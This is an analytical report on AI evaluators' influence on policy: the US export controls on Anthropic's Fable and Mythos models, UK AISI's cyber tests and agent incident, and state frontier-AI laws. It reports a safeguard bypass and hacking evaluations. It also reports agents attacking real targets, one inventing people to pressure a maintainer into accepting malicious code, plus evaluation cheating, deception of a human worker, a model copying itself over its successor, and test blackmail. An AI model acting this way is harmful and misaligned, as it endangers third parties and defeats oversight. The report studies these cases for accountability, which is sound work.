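| Reaching Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and he was on the phone within 75 minutes |
| Fixing the problem | Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model | The company never refused, and officials gave it no details |
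| The bypass | It opened up dangerous hacking abilities | It was narrow, and weaker public models could do the same |

A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response. But the accounts differ less on the third point than they seem to. Cai and Haslett describe Amodei defending the safeguards and arguing that a specific bypass was much less risky than a general one. Officials who wanted the model withdrawn that afternoon could easily have heard this as a refusal. They were probably right that Anthropic resisted, but Anthropic also had a fair complaint, because 90 minutes is very little time to investigate a flaw that nobody has described.

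### How serious was Amazon's finding?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same problems on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

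This is the right comparison, because a jailbreak is dangerous only if it gives attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, and its account became slightly less reassuring over time. On 12 June it had mentioned only the discovery of minor, already known vulnerabilities, not the demonstration code.

Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought Fable had given the kind of help people need to defend their systems. Anthropic had given her the report, so her view may not be representative, but CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that dozens of other practitioners also called the controls misguided.

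The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes the best case for intervening. Anthropic itself had decided that the version with fewer safeguards was too risky to release to the public, and if people could easily jailbreak Fable, they would have something close to that version. This is a good reason to worry about jailbreaks in general, but it justifies this intervention only with evidence that this jailbreak gave access to the model's unusual abilities. Officials told Fox Business that it did but have not published any evidence, and the NSA reportedly concluded only that someone could remove the safeguards.

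A short pause would have been reasonable while the NSA found out how far the bypass went. A ban on every foreign national, including Anthropic's British and Canadian researchers, is much harder to defend.

### What caused the controls?

Amazon's finding passes the hoop test, because officials had it the day before Lutnick sent his letter. The timing is also hard to explain without the finding. People close to Anthropic say officials knew the launch date in advance and didn't object. Fable had been on sale for two days when Jassy called, and it was no longer available about a day later.

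The administration's concerns about Fable may have partly prompted Amazon's report. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the company was answering a request from the administration for feedback. If that is true, officials were already uneasy about Fable and looking for problems. Amazon's report may still have been decisive, but officials were already inclined to believe it.

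Lutnick's letter doesn't fit the finding well. He said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He also restricted Mythos 5. A hole in Fable's safeguards doesn't explain why the government would take Mythos away from trusted partners, who already had a version with fewer safeguards.

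An earlier scare probably helps to explain why officials chose export controls and covered both models. A couple of weeks before, the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company cut off this access without needing the threat. Officials already had export controls in mind when Amazon called, and Amazon's report explains why they acted on 12 June.

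However, the letter's wording is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lutnick may have chosen it to fit the law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that he used a rule that lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence. The section he cited concerns military-intelligence users from particular countries, so he had to mention such users whatever his real reason was. He didn't explain which military uses he had in mind, or why the order covered all foreign nationals.

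Anthropic's bad relations with the administration may also have played a part. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" because it would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance inside the United States or for weapons that operate without human control. Sacks denied that the controls were connected to this dispute, Fortune (2026) reported, and a White House official told Axios the same. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, which shows that companies could face restrictions without being out of favour. But the request to OpenAI came before launch, whereas Anthropic received an order after its model was already out. Distrust probably made officials less patient with Anthropic's arguments.

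One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If this is right, Fable would still have gone offline had Amodei agreed to a pause, but without an export order. So the finding, which the NSA backed, probably led the government to intervene, and Anthropic's response helped determine what form the intervention took.

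### What did CAISI do?

Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the controls, and Axios's reconstruction of the 24 hours before the order doesn't mention it. CAISI is part of the department that imposed the controls, but the White House asked the NSA for a technical opinion. The tests before the launch did little to help Fable. They had found no universal jailbreak, but a narrow one was still possible, and officials had no agreed standard for how bad a jailbreak had to be to justify restrictions.

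CAISI had a larger role afterwards. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA said the changes weren't good enough, and that Anthropic then made further fixes (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). This is the best public evidence that a CAISI finding affected the case. It comes from the government's side and describes a specific judgment with a specific result.

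Anthropic gave a more flattering account in its post of 30 June, writing that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI was then under instructions not to publish its assessments, so readers had no report to check this against. Cybersecurity Dive repeated the claim but attributed it to Anthropic. The official's remarks to Axios support the claim that CAISI tested the safeguards, but not the praise.

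The two accounts are also hard to reconcile. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is odd that it sent Anthropic back to do more work. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong overall and still wanted this particular gap closed. Or each side may have passed on only the part of CAISI's opinion that suited it. Anthropic wanted to show that Fable had been safe all along, and the official had a reason to show that the controls had achieved something.

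Even if the official's account is accurate, it is unclear how much difference CAISI made. The NSA also rejected the changes, and Anthropic could hardly have ignored the NSA. CAISI probably influenced what Anthropic had to fix, but the company might have had to make the same fixes without CAISI.

### Why did the government lift the controls?

Lutnick gave only a general explanation. He cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of his department that runs export controls, and said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

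The obvious candidate is Anthropic's new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That is a big improvement, though not a complete fix. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx0.63$$

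Anthropic's answer is that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic said could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic was right, the classifier did little to reduce what an attacker could learn. It also blocked more harmless coding requests. Its main value may have been to show officials that the company would do what they asked. A source familiar with the administration's thinking had told Axios in mid-June that, without perfect safeguards, the dispute might simply come down to an "attitude fix".

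The classifier also can't explain the first easing, because Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 while keeping the controls on Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes his letter of 26 June, in which he cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He also kept the right to change the list of organisations at any time. This suggests that officials cared about who could use Mythos and whether they could control it.

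Anthropic's commitments have better documentary support than any other explanation for the release. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. In his final letter, which iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* summarises from Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic didn't keep its commitments. That is nearly conclusive evidence that they were a condition of the release. It doesn't show that they were enough on their own, and the government might have refused the deal if it still had doubts about Fable's safeguards.

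Commercial and legal pressure probably made both sides want a quick settlement. The controls undermined the administration's own programme to export American AI, as its former adviser Dean Ball complained in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). The government's legal position was also shaky. Fable's users receive answers but not the model itself, so it isn't obvious that access counts as an export, and a company sued over this on 23 June. Quartz reported that the NSA had sought exceptions to keep using Mythos. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and open hostility from the White House could have hindered this, as Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

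These pressures may explain why the controls lasted weeks rather than months, but they don't explain why Mythos came back before Fable or why Anthropic had to make a second round of fixes. The commitments and the testing explain those details better.

### Who got heard

Amazon had access to officials that few evaluators have. Its chief executive could call the Treasury Secretary, and the government acted the next day on an unpublished report. Amazon was also unusually credible. As a major investor in Anthropic, it stood to lose money if the models went offline, so officials had no obvious reason to think it was exaggerating.

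After the models went offline, Anthropic enlisted an outside cybersecurity expert, but this worsened its relations with the administration, which regarded the expert as a "radical Democrat", Axios reported. The expert's politics had no bearing on whether weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

Speed and access also have drawbacks. Jassy may have intended only a general warning, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The AI Daily Brief, but it led to a ban within a day. An evaluator's report would normally compare the model with others already on sale, which was what officials most needed to know. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. It is drafting the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and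 Google.

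## Has the UK AI Security Institute changed British policy?

UK AISI has influenced how British ministers talk about the risks of AI, and probably some of their plans for AI agents that act outside their instructions. It has not persuaded them to pass a law on frontier models. Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted one of the institute's warnings when he spoke to MPs in November 2026. But his government still had no frontier AI bill, and companies could refuse to let the institute test an unreleased model.

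### Tests of hacking ability

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI tested it on two kinds of task. The simpler kind was capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve hidden data. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

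A real attack takes many such steps in a row, so the institute also built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, from a first look around a company's network to complete control of it. The institute estimates a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes systems that run industrial machinery.

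The simulated networks had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access to them.

In May, a newer version of the model finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The rise from three to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, and nine of the 20 attempts were going to succeed whichever version made them, the chance of the newer version getting at least six of the nine would be

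$$\sum_{k=6}^{9}\frac{\binom{9}{k}\binom{11}{10-k}}{\binom{20}{10}}\approx0.18$$

Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because no model had finished it before.

The institute also measures time horizons for hacking, much as METR does for software, but at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year instead of nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The institute couldn't say by how much, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

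This speed matters to a government because restricting the best models only briefly delays wider access to similar abilities. In July, UK AISI found that leading open models, which anyone can download, had hacking abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, open models would match the April version of Mythos Preview at hacking between August and November 2026.

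The most direct official response to these tests was advice. UK AISI passes on what it learns to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, which publishes guidance for businesses. But it is hard to find guidance that resulted from a particular test. The two bodies published a joint post on AI and cyber defence before the first Mythos result came out. After the test, the institute advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access to systems and keep good logs, which would have been good advice even without Mythos.

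### Agents that attacked real targets

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 19 actions by AI agents that went beyond a test and targeted real people and organisations. They occurred in July 2026, in 10 of 122 runs that the institute was using to compare an old cyber range with a new one. The runs involved seven models. The agents had access to the open internet, and the testers had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking.

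Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates aren't a reliable guide to how often the models would misbehave independently, because some agents found and used accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left behind. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

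In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human reviewer rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only someone's vigilance had prevented it.

UK AISI was partly to blame. It had given the agents open internet access without monitoring designed to watch them as they worked. In some runs it had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it couldn't succeed within the rules. The institute also had some warning, because a week before it discovered the incident, it had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. To its credit, it stopped the runs within about an hour of the first alert and published an account of its mistakes.

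On 28 September the institute reported in *Updates on AISI's work* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. With OpenAI's cyber filters off, Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The finding made it harder to dismiss the July incident as a result of one badly designed test or one company's model.

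Two weeks later, on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced several measures in a speech at Imperial College London. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) reports that UK AISI, the NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would work out how to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. Narayan planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to cover "loss-of-control" risks and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. He also wanted to use frontier AI more to find weaknesses in government computer systems, extending two pilots that had already helped to fix over a thousand possible vulnerabilities, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

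The plan to report near misses fits the July incident well, since the agents tried to do harm and failed, and the dates also fit. But OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations, and Infosecurity Magazine linked the plan for containing incidents to all of these cases. Narayan would probably have announced something similar without UK AISI's findings. The institute may have more influence on the details, because it is one of the three bodies writing the containment plan and has had to contain such an incident itself.

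The details were still vague in October. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, complained that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, 2026) that a reporting duty might apply only to victims, meaning operators of essential services, and not to AI companies. That would be a serious weakness. The main target in July was an open-source software project, so a duty on hospitals and power companies probably wouldn't have required anyone to report what happened.

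### The letter to the Prime Minister

The best evidence of UK AISI's influence dates from the end of November. On 29 November, its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The next day, Burnham quoted this conclusion to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister.

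The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports more of the letter. The directors wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had therefore "come a lot closer in recent months". They also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

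Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also said he would seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives UK AISI a part in this. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and the government is offering the institute's expertise to other countries.

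The letter itself probably didn't cause these decisions, because a government can hardly plan a Cabinet committee and a G20 agreement overnight. Burnham had been talking to the institute in the days before and asked it to publish the letter. He seems to have used it to explain publicly what the institute had already told him.

Those earlier conversations may well have mattered, but Burnham had other reasons to act. On 28 November he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The week before, a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He also told MPs there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Bank of England had just flagged risks from frontier AI, and the NCSC had warned Britain to prepare for an AI-powered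 attack on its critical infrastructure within two years.

The cyberattacks explain why Burnham ordered a review of every department's defences, but not why he was worried about AI systems that build their successors. He must have got that idea from people who follow AI research closely, and Downing Street credits both UK AISI and the heads of the AI companies. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) goes further by describing his comments as based on the institute's research, including its estimates of how fast hacking ability was growing. Without UK AISI, Burnham might have heard the same warning only from people who sell AI, and the institute could not have told him whether to believe them. This is conceptual influence, and the evidence for it is better than in any of the American cases.

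| Measure | Did the government mention UK AISI? | Was it already planned? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint post with the NCSC, spring 2026 | Yes, as co-author | It came out before the first Mythos result |
| Plan for containing incidents with AI agents, October | Yes, as a partner | Apparently not |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not as a reason for the bill | Yes, it was already before Parliament |
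| £500 million in the Budget | No, though some of it is for testing frontier AI | It adds to £200 million from the last Spending Review |
| National Cyber Action Plan, due 9 December | No | Ministers had promised it in October |
| Cabinet committee on AI | Yes, as a source of the Prime Minister's concern | Apparently not |
| "Manchester Compact" | Yes, as the author of proposed standards | Apparently not, though Britain's turn to lead the G20 was coming anyway |

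UK AISI features most in the newest and least binding measures. The bill and most of the money are for ordinary cyber defence, which the government had good reason to improve anyway. The £500 million also has to cover AI-powered defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, and Downing Street did not say how much would go to testing.

By the end of November, Downing Street had mentioned only one of Narayan's amendments, which would commit the government to reviewing whether the bill should cover its own services. That amendment responds to the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Downing Street's summary of the bill mentioned neither near misses nor loss of control. Ministers may still add them, but the attack affected the bill sooner than the institute's tests did.

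### Why is there still no frontier AI bill?

The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. By then, ministers had had five months to consider the Mythos results and several weeks to consider the July incident. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* (2026) reports that the previous Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, had promised comprehensive AI legislation, and that the government had rejected a "kill switch" power to shut down an AI model in an emergency.

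A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country had an approach to AI regulation that was "fit for purpose". The committee's case had little to do with UK AISI's tests. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concentrated on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, with examples such as the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places. Ministers had told UK AISI in 2025 not to work on bias, so its tests could not have contributed much to this part of the debate.

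Sobel also introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), which mentions UK AISI's research on cheating as part of the background. Bills like this, from individual MPs without government support, rarely become law.

The government's reply to the human-rights committee was due by 14 November (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026, *AI & Human Rights*). The measures Downing Street announced at the end of that month did not include an AI bill.

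The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, dealt more directly with the institute's subject. It listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any legal power to get access to models. The MPs opened with recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems. They had heard from developers who promised not to release unsafe models, but the companies apply different safety standards and each judges whether its own models meet them.

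The MPs wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* (2026), the bill would create a regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could require independent checks, pause dangerous training and block a release. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

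UK AISI's work has probably helped make this kind of bill conceivable, because MPs can now point to a British institution that knows how to test frontier models. But MPs could also have learned about the recent incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers, who had the most access to the institute's findings, were slower than Parliament to call for a law. In October, Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but did not say whether a law was necessary yet.

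UK AISI's findings don't settle whether Britain should pass an AI law. A minister could accept them all and still think that a British law would have little effect on companies based in America, or would drive investment away. The institute can show that a model is dangerous, but it takes a political and legal judgment to decide whether a law would make it less so.

### Testing by permission

Events in September 2026 showed how much the institute depends on permission to test new models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (2026) describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. UK AISI said in a letter that month that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

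By 12 October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan would not promise this would last. He said anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A legal right to test models would help, but its effect would be limited. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. That would work on a company that was merely reluctant, because it would risk losing British customers. It would work less well if the American government told the company not to share the model, because the company would then have to break one country's rules or stay out of Britain, the smaller market.

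Giving the institute the power to ban models could reduce its access to them. Companies currently give UK AISI unreleased models and let it turn off their filters, but they might share less if it could use the results to stop a release. The committee's plan for a separate regulator would reduce this problem, though companies would still know that the institute's evidence could reach the regulator.

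### Does being close to ministers help?

UK AISI and the government influence each other. In 2025, ministers added "Security" to the institute's name and set new priorities to match. Its best-known work since then has been on hacking, but the new name did not create this work, because the institute had been testing AI models' hacking abilities since 2023. However, it no longer looks for bias, where its findings might have embarrassed other government departments.

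Ministers clearly listen to the institute because it is close to them. Its directors could write to the Prime Minister on a Sunday and have him quote them to MPs the next day. Until September, its chief technology officer was also his adviser on AI. Few academics or independent evaluators could expect such access.

The worry is that, in return for this, the institute keeps quiet about what ministers should do. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. When the institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, the government stressed that it was "not intended to make policy recommendations" (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). After the Mythos tests and the July incident, UK AISI told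 organisations to improve their security but did not say whether Parliament should regulate the companies that build the models.

The institute seems free to publish unwelcome facts. It gave a detailed account of its own failures in July, and in a letter to Burnham it was blunt about the limits of current safety techniques. In October it published its view of the technical practices that AI companies most urgently need. But Burnham himself asked for the letter to be made public, and the October publication came out on the same day as Narayan's speech, so it was hardly a challenge to him. Publishing a finding that undercut a minister's plans would be a better test of the institute's independence.

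Staying out of policy is a reasonable rule for a testing body, and the business committee's plan depends on it. The rule works only if the findings are public, so that MPs and others can draw the conclusions the institute leaves out. But no law requires ministers to let UK AISI keep publishing.

Outside scrutiny of the institute is at an early stage. After the July incident, the institute said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. The two were still discussing its scope. METR has the right expertise, but UK AISI is one of its funders. The review is meant to examine the incident, so Parliament is unlikely to learn from it whether the institute's work changes what ministers decide.

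## Have evaluators' proposals been written into law?

California and Illinois require large developers to say in advance which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions they would take. This was one of the evaluators' main proposals, and many AI companies had accepted this form of it before it became law. The EU has a similar rule for companies that sign its Code of Practice. Evaluators' second proposal, that outsiders should check the developers, has met more resistance. California dropped a plan for compulsory audits and New York's law doesn't require them, but Illinois became the first state to require them every year.

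### From an evaluator's proposal to company policy

METR was still called ARC Evals when it made the first proposal. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked developers to commit themselves on five points:

- **Limits:** which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue building more powerful models.
- **Protections:** which precautions are needed to contain the risk.
- **Evaluation:** how the developer will test for early signs of those capabilities.
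- **Response:** whether it will pause if its precautions fall behind.
- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check that it is keeping its promises.

For example, a model might be able to guide a would-be terrorist through making a pathogen. The developer would then have to stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from taking the model. If it couldn't prevent the misuse, it would not deploy the model, even internally. If it couldn't prevent the theft, it would stop developing models with such abilities until its security improved.

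A conditional promise like this is easier to agree on than a general pause. Even someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can accept it, because it restricts little until a test finds a danger. But it works only if the tests are reliable, and METR admitted that they might miss real dangers or constantly raise false alarms.

METR called its proposal a first step for companies and not a substitute for regulation. It hoped companies' experience would later help governments write rules, including rules on audits.

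Anthropic was the first large developer to adopt such a policy. The Anthropic (2023) policy took effect on 19 September, a week before METR published its proposal, but METR had already been discussing the idea with several parties, and Anthropic's announcement credited ARC Evals with originating the approach that inspired the policy. This is very good evidence that an evaluator influenced a company, though a company's policy is not government policy.

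OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's influence on these two frameworks is less clear. The companies could have been following Anthropic, or responding to the British government, whose technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, was already talking about responsible scaling in September 2023. The next month her department listed "responsible capability scaling" first in a guide for AI companies.

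### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments got 16 companies to sign the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that they also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. This promise is close to what METR calls a "response".

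For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the commitments mostly restated what they already did, but that doesn't explain why the other companies signed. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Samsung, Mistral AI in France and Zhipu.ai in China among the signatories. The two governments had turned a practice of three American developers into a voluntary international norm. At the same summit, the UK government announced that 27 nations would develop shared thresholds of their own, but they did not advance this plan in Paris.

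### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, but it gives few details. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides them. Under its safety and security chapter, each developer should define tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The developer must describe the precautions each tier would need, and may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

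Independent experts drafted the Code for the AI Office, and companies and nonprofits commented on the drafts. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups on safety, and one of his vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped found UK AISI. The drafters therefore knew evaluators' ideas well, but they could also have taken the tiers from the frameworks companies had published since Seoul.

Companies' existing practice made the chapter easier to accept. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, and xAI signed only this chapter. Meta had published its own framework but refused to sign, so a company that follows a practice voluntarily may not agree to let a regulator supervise it. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

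### Why SB 53 requires thresholds

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, is the easiest case to trace because a legislative committee explained why it changed the bill. The bill's 8 July 2025 version required developers to describe their tests and precautions but did not mention thresholds. Eight days later, *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reported that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had agreed to add thresholds.

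The committee relied on a report by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had appointed. The experts quoted Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning" threshold for hacking, and OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The committee concluded that thresholds show how a developer judges risk, and that outside experts could test models against them to check the developer's claims.

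This is nearly conclusive evidence that companies' published practice led to the threshold clause, but much weaker evidence of METR's influence, because the committee doesn't mention METR's proposal here. METR could only have influenced the clause through Anthropic, the other developers and the governor's experts. Developers might have invented something similar without METR, since laboratories already matched their precautions to the danger of the pathogens they handled. METR probably made the practice more uniform and led developers to adopt it earlier, which would still count as influence on the law.

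Wiener's office acknowledged the law's origins in a press release, which said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". In a letter supporting the bill, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. METR was not among the bill's sponsors or listed supporters, but Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, was.

Evaluators' test results also reached the committee. Its second *SB 53* analysis (September 2025) described how GPT-4 told a human worker that it was visually impaired so that the worker would help it get past a test meant to block bots. ARC Evals ran that experiment, but the committee cited OpenAI for it. The committee also cited Apollo Research's finding that a model due for replacement had tried to copy itself over its successor.

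An exception in the law suggests that such tests influenced it. Developers must report an incident in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, unless this happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Whoever wrote the exception must have known that people run such evaluations. They could have learned this from Anthropic, which had reported a test in which its own model tried blackmail. The exception is therefore better evidence that this kind of testing influenced the law than that any particular evaluator did.

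California's SB 53 passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as using the same core template. The Illinois clause on thresholds is identical to California's, so the amendment that Wiener accepted in July 2025 shaped the law in at least one other state.

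### How much of the proposal survived?

The companies' promise to pause is missing from SB 53.

| METR's proposal | Seoul commitments | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Companies set thresholds | Tiers based on capabilities | Developers define and publish thresholds |
| Protections | Companies explain their precautions | Precautions for each tier | Developers describe their precautions |
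| Evaluation | Companies assess risks | Detailed duties to test models | Developers publish summaries of their assessments |
| Response | No development or deployment if risks are too high | Go ahead only if risks are acceptable | Review precautions before deployment, but no duty to pause |
| Accountability | Public frameworks | Reports to the AI Office and, with exceptions, external evaluators | Incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, fines of up to $1 million |

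SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a company writes that it will pause at a certain threshold, California can fine it for continuing. But the company chooses the threshold and can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic, for example, loosened its own policy in 2026.

METR had expected outsiders to ask for stricter standards than developers had set for themselves. California's legislature instead made the developers' own standards enforceable. A company can no longer quietly ignore its framework when a rival is about to release a better model, but the law does little about a developer whose framework was weak from the start.

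### How California lost its audits

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to hire outside auditors. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 on the grounds that it covered only the largest models and was not based on enough evidence, not because of the audits. In his veto message he pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, which was developing evidence-based guidance on national security risks. He thus used the institute's existence as one argument against a law that would have required more outside checking. This use was symbolic, since he didn't cite any of the institute's findings.

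Newsom's experts then supported outside assessment. They argued that developers alone cannot fully understand a new technology's risks, and that outsiders are more numerous, more varied and more independent of the companies. However, commenters on their draft warned that there were few qualified evaluators, no agreed standards and serious obstacles to accessing models.

In July 2025 the Assembly committee tried to satisfy both sides by adding annual audits to SB 53 but delaying them until 2030, so that a market for AI auditors could develop. Auditors would have checked whether a developer was following its safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to check.

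The audits were gone by 5 September. The committee's second analysis gives the reason as "to address opposition concerns". The same round of amendments, together with the rewriting of the bill's reporting rules, took away other provisions that would have helped evaluators:

- Developers would have had to reveal how long outside testers had access to a model before release, and whether they had limited what the testers could tell the public or officials. They now have to summarise only "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".
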